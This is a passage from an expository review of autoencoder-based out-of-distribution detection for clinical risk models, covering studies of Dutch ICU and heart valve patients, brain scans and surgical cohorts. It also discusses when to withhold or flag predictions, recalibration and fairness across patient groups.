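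Weighting is less vulnerable to this problem. If weighting matched the predictors perfectly and p(y|x) were the same, the expected mortality and expected Brier scores would also match. Hospital 1 would be a useful check because its unweighted mortality is almost as low as hospital 5's. If its weighted mortality came close to 3.4%, the weights would be working there, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues report weighted mortality only for hospital 5.

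Evaluators can correct for the effect of mortality without new data. For each group, they can average p(1 − p) over the predicted risks p to get the Brier score expected if the model is correct. An actual score well above this suggests a fault in the predictions. Nieboer and colleagues applied the same idea to the AUROC by simulating outcomes from the predicted risks. When mortality is low, wrong predictions have little effect on the Brier score, so evaluators should also compare the number of deaths in each group with the number the model predicted.

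### Five to eight deaths in each tenth

A tenth of a hospital's patients is between 167 and 267 people, of whom 5 to 8 would die at that hospital's average mortality. With so few deaths, the Brier score varies widely by chance. At hospital 4, for example, a tenth has about 200 patients and, on average, 8 deaths. Even if every patient had the same risk, the number of deaths would usually be between 3 and 14, and the Brier score between 0.015 and 0.066. A sharp rise in the Brier score in one tenth is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts poorly for those patients.

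Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events for an external validation, and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the spread of its predictions. To show how a small sample can mislead, they simulated 100 validations of a covid-19 model whose predictions were correct by design. Each validation had 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk ranged from 0% to about 30%.

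The five Dutch hospitals each have fewer than 100 deaths in total, ranging from about 45 to 81. A hospital with a mortality of 3.3% would need some 30,000 patients to have 100 deaths in every tenth of its patients, which is more than the whole register contains.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation suggests that even the scores for whole hospitals are imprecise. The internal test sets have 1,600 to 1,800 patients and the external hospitals about 2,000, so a difference of up to 0.011 between the two Brier scores could be due to chance. The largest difference that mortality alone produces in the table above is smaller, at 0.007.

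The OOD group had the worse score at all five hospitals, which is better evidence than any single curve. If the group were equally likely to have the better or the worse score at each hospital, this would happen only once in 32 times. OOD patients therefore probably do have worse scores, although higher mortality could be the reason. Pooling the OOD patients from the five hospitals would give a much more precise estimate. If a fifth of all patients were OOD, the pooled group would have about 2,100 people and, at average mortality, at least 70 deaths.

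In an appendix, Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeat the comparison between ID-like and OOD patients using the AUROC and again report differences in performance. This is useful because the AUROC does not automatically change with mortality. But a lower AUROC in the OOD group could still reflect case mix, and the OOD groups are small. With 10 deaths among 220 patients, an AUROC of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.84.

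### Three Dutch intensive care units

In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) used reconstruction error on far more patients and a more common outcome. They studied 44,837 patients from three intensive care units: an academic hospital in Amsterdam and two teaching hospitals, OLVG in Amsterdam and Maasstad in Rotterdam. The outcome, readmission or death within seven days of leaving intensive care, occurred in 6.6% of patients. They trained a prediction model and an autoencoder at each hospital, and another pair on the combined data from the two teaching hospitals.

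Cardiac surgery was the main difference between the hospitals. It accounted for about half the patients at the academic hospital and at OLVG, while Maasstad does not perform it. Among OLVG patients, the scores from the Maasstad and OLVG autoencoders had a correlation of only 0.48, which rose to 0.87 when Dam and colleagues excluded cardiac surgery patients. This is good evidence that reconstruction error can detect a difference in case mix between hospitals, and that two networks trained at different hospitals give largely similar scores once their patients are alike.

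The next table shows how the models performed on the academic hospital's patients. The last column gives the average predicted risk after cardiac surgery. The actual rate was 2.2%.

| Where the model was trained | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, cardiac surgery | AUROC, other patients | Predicted risk after cardiac surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic hospital | 76.5% | 77.3% | 68.1% | 3.2% |
| OLVG | 70.5% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 8.5% |
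| Maasstad | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.9% | 6.0% |
| OLVG and Maasstad | 71.1% | 75.9% | 66.6% | 6.8% |

The OLVG model ranked patients almost as well as the local model within each group, but its overall AUROC was six points lower. It predicted an average risk of 8.5% for cardiac surgery patients, whose actual rate was 2.2%, and 11.3% for other patients, whose actual rate was 9.2%. It therefore often ranked a cardiac surgery patient above someone who was much more likely to return to intensive care.

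OLVG has many cardiac surgery patients, so a lack of such patients in the development data is not the obvious cause. Dam and colleagues suggest that the relation between a patient's condition and the risk varies between hospitals. OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive surgery, and each hospital has its own strict discharge protocol. The recorded predictors must also differ, because the same model predicted an average risk of only 4.7% for OLVG's own cardiac surgery patients, close to their actual rate of 4.3%.

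Dam and colleagues grouped patients by their reconstruction error under the autoencoder trained on the two teaching hospitals' data. The AUROC of the models from those hospitals stayed fairly stable as the error rose, although they should have done worse on patients less like their own. The AUROC of the academic hospital's model started higher and fell. Without cardiac surgery patients, all the models performed about equally well. The fall in the academic hospital model's AUROC may therefore reflect a changing mix of surgical and other patients as the error rose, and have little to do with how closely each patient resembled the model's development data.

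Every model did worse on patients above the 99th percentile of reconstruction error, and by a similar amount. If these declines were measured in the academic hospital's 15,328 patients, only about 150 patients were above that percentile, and at the average rate they would have had about nine events. The similar declines suggest that these patients' outcomes are hard for any model to predict, including one trained at their own hospital.

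To limit differences in recording, Dam and colleagues left out the number of measurements and took logarithms of skewed laboratory values. They also replaced the level of one heart enzyme with whether staff had measured it, because two hospitals used different kinds of test. They note that autoencoders are sensitive to such differences. Giovanni Cinà is an author of both this study and the heart valve study, so the two are not fully independent. The company Pacmed sells the prediction model, and the academic hospital is entitled to royalties from it.

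### Healthy people with high errors

A study of brain measurements shows how much a change of site can raise the error in people with no known illness. In *Using deep autoencoders to identify abnormal brain structural patterns in neuropsychiatric disorders*, Pinaya, Mechelli and Sato (2018) trained an autoencoder on scans of 1,113 healthy adults from one American project, using 104 measurements of the thickness or volume of brain regions. They then scored patients and healthy volunteers of the same age range from two other collections, standardising every feature with the mean and standard deviation of the training group.

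| Group | Average reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Training group | 0.32 |
| Held-out people from the same project | 0.40 |
| Healthy volunteers, schizophrenia collection | 0.97 |
| Patients with schizophrenia | 1.14 |
| Healthy volunteers, autism collection | 1.09 |
| People with autism | 1.27 |

The held-out people are the fairer baseline because the network had not trained on them. Compared with them, healthy people in the other collections had errors that were higher by 0.57 or 0.69. Schizophrenia or autism added a further 0.17 or 0.18, so the change of collection had more than three times the effect of the diagnosis. Within each collection, the error separated patients from volunteers with an AUROC of 0.71 for schizophrenia and 0.64 for autism.

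If the errors are roughly normally distributed, they would separate the healthy volunteers of the two collections with an AUROC of about 0.62, almost as well as they separate people with autism from their own controls. An evaluator who scored the two groups of volunteers without knowing their origin could easily conclude that one group was ill.

Differences between scanners probably explain much of this, but the groups also differed in sex. Men, who have larger brains on average, made up 44% of the training group and 88% of the volunteers in the autism collection. Pinaya and colleagues compared patients only with volunteers from the same collection to avoid the effects of site, scanner and population.

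Correcting for scanner effects does not remove the problem. *Neurofind* (Vieira, Baecker and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool from the same research group, trained on 3,362 healthy people. The tool adjusts each new scan for image quality and scanner effects before computing the error, then rescales the error so that the training group has a median of 0 and an interquartile range of 1. Two groups of healthy people from new sites still had medians of 0.91 and 1.10. Only 26% and 21% of them fell within the tool's normal range, which must include more than half of the training group. Some of this difference could arise because the tool's scale is based on errors on its own training records.

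The tool clearly separated patients with Alzheimer's disease, whose median score was 2.46, from their healthy controls, whose median was 0.91. For schizophrenia, the medians were 1.38 for patients and 1.10 for controls, and the difference was not statistically significant. Vieira and colleagues advise researchers always to include comparable healthy people from their own site and to interpret patients' scores relative to that group.

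If a hospital uses a threshold from the development data and its equipment or recording raises everyone's error, many ordinary patients will count as out-of-distribution (OOD). The Dutch heart register reduces this risk because all centres follow one data dictionary, although clinicians can still apply a definition differently. The share of patients in class 3 of the New York Heart Association scale, a doctor's judgement of how far symptoms limit activity, was 33.5% at hospital 5 and 64.6% at hospital 4. Ranking a hospital's patients by error is safer than applying a fixed threshold, because an increase that affects everyone equally doesn't change the ranking.

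### Six surgical cohorts

In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do better in populations that resemble their development data. They did not use an autoencoder. Their patients had surgery at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The researchers analysed patients who had surgery alone separately from those who also had chemotherapy, with five hospitals in each analysis. They trained models at each hospital to predict recurrence within five years from seven kinds of predictor, such as the number and size of the tumours, and tested them at the other four.

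Calibration error was the average gap between predicted and actual risk, and dissimilarity was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. Calibration tended to be worse when the divergence was greater, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. The models from Johns Hopkins in Baltimore had an average gap below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 in Graz, so validating them only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have made them look widely applicable.

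Bertsimas and colleagues computed the divergence from the predictors and the outcome together, which weakens the apparent support for similarity scores. When they used only the difference in average five-year outcome between two hospitals, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.74, at least as strong as those from comparing the full distributions.

Part of that relationship follows arithmetically from differences in survival between the hospitals. Among patients treated with surgery alone, 22% at Johns Hopkins were alive without recurrence at five years, compared with 62% in Graz. A model that is right on average at Johns Hopkins will be wrong by up to 40 percentage points in Graz unless its predictors account for the difference. The p-values, all 0.004 or less, also overstate the certainty, because the 20 pairs of hospitals in each analysis are formed from only five hospitals and so are not independent.

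The recorded predictors explain some of the differences in outcome between hospitals. For example, patients in Graz had 1.1 liver tumours on average, against 2.9 at Johns Hopkins. The predictors explain other differences much less well. At the Cleveland Clinic, 54% of patients were free of recurrence at five years, against 25% in Rotterdam, even though the Cleveland patients had slightly larger tumours and more often had cancer in the lymph nodes or at the edge of the removed tissue. They did have fewer tumours on average (2.1 against 2.9) and a lower average level of CEA, a tumour marker in the blood (63 against 83 nanograms per millilitre). A score based on predictors could rate the two groups as fairly similar and miss the difference in risk.

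Bertsimas and colleagues also tried to make the models more transferable by weighting their training patients towards the results of a meta-analysis. Weights based on predicted risk tended to work better than weights that also adjusted for the predictors. The researchers attribute this to poor reporting of the predictors in the published studies, so the result doesn't prove that differences in predictors matter less.

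A well-matched model may still be of little use to doctors. The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, where recurrence was also relatively uncommon. But it gave almost everyone there a risk between 20% and 45%, and using it to decide who should have chemotherapy was hardly better than treating every patient.

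## Whether a high score predicts a wrong prediction, and how to act on it

A high reconstruction error indicates that a patient differs from the model's development data, but a doctor needs to know whether the model's prediction for that patient is likely to be wrong. Unfamiliar patients and wrong predictions often don't coincide, which affects what a hospital should do when a patient scores above the threshold.

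### Unfamiliar patients and wrong predictions

Emergency and urgent admissions are the clearest case of models predicting poorly without a warning. When Ulmer and colleagues left these patients out of the MIMIC-III training data, no method detected them much better than chance. Yet the mortality models' AUROC for these patients was only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most models on the database as a whole. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a hospital would have to treat several such patients before it noticed the decline, but it might have to treat far more. At a mortality of 13%, it would need roughly 170 patients, including 22 who died, before the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.72 excluded 0.85.

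The drop may be due to a small training sample as well as unfamiliarity. If the mortality models were also trained without emergency patients, they had only about 2,000 elective stays to learn from. Training on 2,000 randomly chosen patients would show how much of the drop came from the small sample.

A model can also be right about unusual patients. The mortality models that Ulmer and colleagues moved between eICU and MIMIC-III still ranked patients well, although the autoencoder easily distinguished the two databases. In *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022) simulated two outcome groups with two features, then moved one group away from its training data. The classifier still got many of the moved cases right, because they remained on the correct side of its boundary. Similarly, a model may correctly predict a high risk of death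 for a patient whose kidney function is worse than anyone's in the development data.

| | Predictions about as good as usual | Predictions worse than usual |
|---|---|---|
| Record looks familiar | Most development patients | Emergency admissions in MIMIC-III |
| Record looks unfamiliar | Patients from the other American database | Dutch intensive care patients above the 99th percentile |

A warning would be justified for the Dutch patients, but switching to another hospital's model wouldn't help, because every model Dam and colleagues tested did worse on them.

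### Checking the model's record on similar patients

Nicora and colleagues try to predict the model's errors directly. They count a prediction as reliable only if it passes two checks, which they call the density principle and the local fit principle. The density principle requires the patient to resemble the training data. For a patient x with m features, of which mₓ fall outside the borders of the training data, the density score is

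1 − mₓ/m

The local fit principle requires the model to have been accurate for the most similar patients with known outcomes. In the simulation, the model had to be right for at least 75% of these patients.

Nicora and colleagues acknowledge that the density score ignores correlations because it treats each feature separately, and they suggest generative models as an improvement. In the blood pressure example, the score would probably flag the patient at (6, 6) and miss the one at (1, −1), the reverse of what reconstruction error does. An autoencoder could replace the density score but not the local fit check, which needs patients with known outcomes.

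In a test of the method on intensive care records, a random forest, which is a classifier that combines many decision trees, was trained on men only. It then predicted death in hospital for 2,273 women and 893 other men.

| Predictions | Survivors, correct | Deaths, correct | Survivors, wrong | Deaths, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,658 | 31 | 30 | 447 |
| Reliable | 1,416 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable | 1,242 | 23 | 30 | 437 |

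(The published figures for missed deaths leave ten patients unaccounted for.)

All 1,424 reliable predictions were correct, but so were 1,265 of the 1,732 unreliable ones (73%). The model itself was also poor. It identified only 31 of 478 deaths, and its 2,689 correct predictions were only slightly more than it would have made by predicting that everyone would survive.

Since nearly all the errors were missed deaths, any group with few deaths would have few errors. Mortality was 0.6% in the reliable group and 27% in the unreliable one. The label therefore separated patients by risk of death much better than the model's own yes/no predictions did. The local fit check probably explains this. The neighbours the model got wrong were mostly people who had died, so low local accuracy was largely a sign of high risk.

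Nicora and colleagues also used the random forest's own uncertainty to decide which predictions to accept. This accepted 67% of the predictions instead of 45%, and 6% of those accepted were wrong. The comparison would be fairer if both methods had accepted the same share. The absence of women from the training data had little effect on either method. The two checks accepted 44% of predictions for women and 47% for men.

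### Combining reconstruction error with other signs

SAGE, which Schreyer and colleagues proposed in February 2025, adds two measures to reconstruction error. It uses a supervised autoencoder, which learns to predict the outcome from the latent code while it learns to rebuild the record. For each new record, SAGE measures the reconstruction error, the distance from the record's latent code to the nearest training codes, and the classifier's confidence. It compares each measure with its distribution in the training data and combines the results into one score, which is low for unfamiliar records.

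Schreyer and colleagues used this score to decide which records to pass to a separate prediction model. On handwritten digits, the model's F1 score was 0.99 for ordinary test images and 0.76 for images the researchers had distorted. Discarding distorted images with a SAGE score below 0.05 raised the 0.76 to 0.90. On small colour photographs, discarding distorted images scoring below 0.2 raised average precision, which summarises how many of a model's positive calls are correct, from 0.44 to 0.86.

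The filter improved the average largely by excluding most of the distorted digits, which had scores at or near zero. It excluded a much smaller share of ordinary images, and even a stricter threshold of 0.1 kept 93.7% of the training digits.

The score that combined reconstruction error, the distance between codes and the classifier's confidence did better than any of the three alone, because one measure could detect distorted images that another missed. Blurring a photograph lowered its reconstruction error, probably because it removes the fine detail that is hard for an autoencoder to reconstruct, but the other two measures still detected the blurred images. The classifier was completely confident on images of pure random noise, but reconstruction error and the distance between codes detected them.

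SAGE can't detect a record that looks like a typical member of the wrong class. A handwritten 5 turned upside down can look like an ordinary 2, and Schreyer and colleagues removed such images before the analysis. Similarly, a blood sample labelled with the wrong patient's name could have normal values and still lead to a wrong prediction.

Schreyer and colleagues did not test SAGE on patient records. Their only tabular dataset has eight measurements for each of 4,177 abalone, and the task was to predict the number of rings in the shell. Filtering reduced the prediction error there too. For tabular clinical data, classifier confidence could be the weakest part of the score. When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied a feature by increasingly large factors, most of their neural networks became more confident about the corrupted records.

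### How many flags are correct

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital, and 50 of them are unlike the development data. A threshold at the 90th percentile flags 95 of the other 950. If it also flags 25 of the 50 and misses the rest, 25 of the 120 flags, or 21%, are correct.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the patients who should be flagged. The table is based on the assumption that the errors of both groups can be rescaled to normal distributions with equal spread. Under that assumption, catching half of the patients who should be flagged with a threshold at the 90th percentile corresponds to a detection AUROC of 82%.

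| Threshold | Unfamiliar patients flagged, of 50 | Familiar patients flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 33.5 | 190 | 15% |
| 90th percentile | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 95th percentile | 17.9 | 47.5 | 27% |
| 99th percentile | 7.4 | 9.5 | 44% |

A prediction can be sound even when the patient is correctly flagged as unfamiliar. Suppose the model gives misleading predictions to 10% of familiar patients and 30% of unfamiliar ones. Of the 1,000 patients, 110 then get misleading predictions, and 17 of those are among the 120 flagged. Withholding every flagged prediction would remove those 17 along with 103 sound ones. Withholding would work better if misleading predictions also became more common among familiar patients as reconstruction error rose, which the Dutch heart valve results may suggest.

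### Withholding the prediction or warning the doctor

Zadorozhny and colleagues intend their detectors to find patients who should not receive a prediction. Dam and colleagues propose a milder response, using a high score to alert doctors to interpret the prediction with caution or disregard it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, published in 2026, likewise recommends alerts that prompt doctors to check the output independently.

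Withholding a flagged prediction makes sense if doctors decide better without it than with it. This depends on how bad the flagged predictions are and on what doctors would otherwise use. In the example above, 86% of the flagged predictions were sound, so withholding them all would be hard to justify unless a misleading prediction did far more harm than a sound one did good.

A warning leaves sound predictions available but relies on the doctor to respond sensibly. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 framework for clinicians, describes two ways this can fail. Doctors may stop paying attention because there are too many alerts (alarm fatigue), or they may follow the algorithm even when their own judgement would have been correct (automation bias). The framework cites a widely used American sepsis model that set off alerts in 18% of hospital stays at one centre but missed two thirds of the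 patients with sepsis.

The 120 flags in the example amount to 12% of patients, which is not far below that. But the hospital could show the warning only beside the prediction, so it doesn't interrupt other work. The warning could also name the features with the largest errors, so the doctor knows what to check.

### Recalibrating or retraining the model

If many patients are unfamiliar to the model, the hospital may do better to change the model. Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend recalibrating it when the predicted risks are too high or too low, and retraining it when it needs to represent the new patients better. Recalibration adjusts the risks but normally keeps the patients in the same order of risk, whereas retraining fits the model again.

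A Dutch study of Pacmed Critical, the commercial intensive care discharge model that Dam and colleagues also examined, illustrates the difference. *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (de Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023) tested the version developed in Amsterdam, where its AUROC was 0.78, on patients at Leiden University Medical Center. The Leiden data covered 10,052 admissions from 2011 to 2019, of which 577 ended in readmission or death. The study used the admissions from 2018 and 2019 to compare the models.

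| Model | Leiden training data | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) |
| Retrained | 2011–2015 | 0.79 (0.76–0.82) |
| Retrained | 2011–2017 | 0.79 (0.76–0.83) |
| Retrained, final | 2011–2019, with cross-validation | 0.79 (0.75–0.82) |

The original model's predicted risks were poorly calibrated, so De Hond and colleagues corrected them with isotonic regression, which fits predicted risks to the observed rates without reversing the order of any two patients. This made the risks accurate on average but could not improve the ranking. Retraining did improve the ranking, and data from 2011 to 2015 were enough to produce the full improvement. However, Leiden also added features on severity and medical specialty, so the new patients may not account for all of it.

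Retraining benefited patients less than the change in AUROC might suggest. De Hond and colleagues measured net benefit, which counts the high-risk patients whom the model correctly identifies and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. For doctors who act on a risk of 5%, net benefit was about 30 per 1,000 patients with the recalibrated original model and 35 with the retrained one.

The obvious characteristics of the Leiden patients would not have predicted the original model's decline. Their mean age was 62, compared with 63 in Amsterdam, their average body mass index was the same, and similar shares had received drugs to support the circulation (71% and 69%). De Hond and colleagues suspect that the decline came from differences in the recorded features and in how the hospitals work. Reconstruction error might have detected the differences in the recorded features, but it could not have shown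 whether they would affect the predictions.

One correction for a whole hospital can also leave large errors in particular groups. In the study by Dam and colleagues, the model from OLVG predicted an average risk of 10.0% for the academic hospital's patients, but their actual rate was 5.9%. Multiplying every risk by 0.59 would fix the average. But cardiac surgery patients would still have a predicted risk of 5.0%, more than twice their actual rate of 2.2%, and the other patients would have a predicted risk of 6.7%, below their actual rate of 9.2%. The hospital would need a separate correction for each group. Reconstruction error might not identify these groups, because the autoencoder trained at OLVG would reconstruct cardiac surgery patients well.

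Dam and colleagues estimate that retraining their model, which has 52 features, requires 7,300 to 8,800 patients. Maasstad, the smallest of their three hospitals by number of patients, recorded about 690 eligible patients a year and would take 11 to 13 years to collect that many. If it flagged 12% of them as unfamiliar, it would gain only about 80 flagged patients a year, with five or six readmissions or deaths among them. A hospital this size would have to pool data with others to retrain a model for its unfamiliar patients.

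Even after retraining, a model may predict poorly for small patient groups. The final Leiden model had an AUROC of 0.79 for surgical patients but 0.62 for internal medicine and 0.63 for gastroenterology. The last two figures are very uncertain, with confidence intervals of 0.44 to 0.79 and 0.40 to 0.92.

### Who loses access to predictions

A threshold at the 90th percentile flags 10% of the development population, but not necessarily 10% of each group within it. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the population and 48% of its members score above the threshold, compared with 8% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 10%, but if the hospital withholds predictions for flagged patients, almost half the minority gets no prediction.

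Small groups are at risk because the autoencoder has few examples of what is normal for them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that withhold low-confidence predictions, where smaller samples lead to lower confidence and minorities therefore lose more predictions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that withholding uncertain predictions can widen differences in accuracy between groups and can reduce accuracy for the groups that already have the worst predictions. It also describes the resulting difference in treatment as possible discrimination.

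Both papers concern model confidence, and the evidence on reconstruction error is more mixed. Under the same assumption about the distributions as before, the detection AUROC of the autoencoder trained only on Caucasian patients in eICU implies that it would flag about 14% of other patients and 10% of Caucasian patients, a modest gap given its training data. Patients with rare medical conditions could be flagged much more often. For the Dutch heart valve patients in a critical state, the entry recording that state could be enough to flag them.

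Patients with a rare outcome face a similar problem. In the Amsterdam data, 4.9% of patients died or returned to intensive care. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a detector can wrongly flag such patients as different from the development data, although the model is meant to identify them. Training a separate detector for each outcome doesn't solve this, they argue, because the hospital would have to predict a patient's outcome before choosing the detector. The hospital could instead run both detectors and use the lower reconstruction error, but the detector for the rare outcome would be trained on only several hundred patients.

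The test by Nicora and colleagues shows how severe the effect can be. Only 8 of the 478 patients who died had a prediction that counted as reliable. A hospital that withheld the predictions counted as unreliable would have used the model almost entirely for patients who survived.

A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group loses the same share of predictions. But this would accept higher reconstruction errors in the groups least represented in the development data, and a small group may have too few patients to set a threshold accurately. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes withholding a prediction only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers for a subgroup, so that a prediction is never withheld just because the sample is small. Whichever rule a hospital uses, it should report how many patients it flags in each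 group and with each outcome. A low rate of flags doesn't always mean that a group's predictions are reliable. The emergency patients in MIMIC-III, for example, had poor predictions and no useful warning.

### Use in hospitals

No published account from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a hospital using reconstruction error to flag patients during routine care, though some hospitals may do this without having published it. The closest documented case is Pacmed Critical, which three Dutch hospitals use. Dam and colleagues computed reconstruction errors for its patients retrospectively and say only that an alert could be valuable. They call for prospective studies of whether the model itself improves care.

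A hospital could first compute the score without showing it to doctors, and later compare the accuracy of flagged and unflagged predictions. If 12% of patients were flagged and 5.9% of those died or returned to intensive care, it would take about 14,000 discharges to observe 100 such outcomes among flagged patients. The academic hospital averages about 815 eligible patients a year, so it would need about 17 years. The three hospitals together could do it in about five years.
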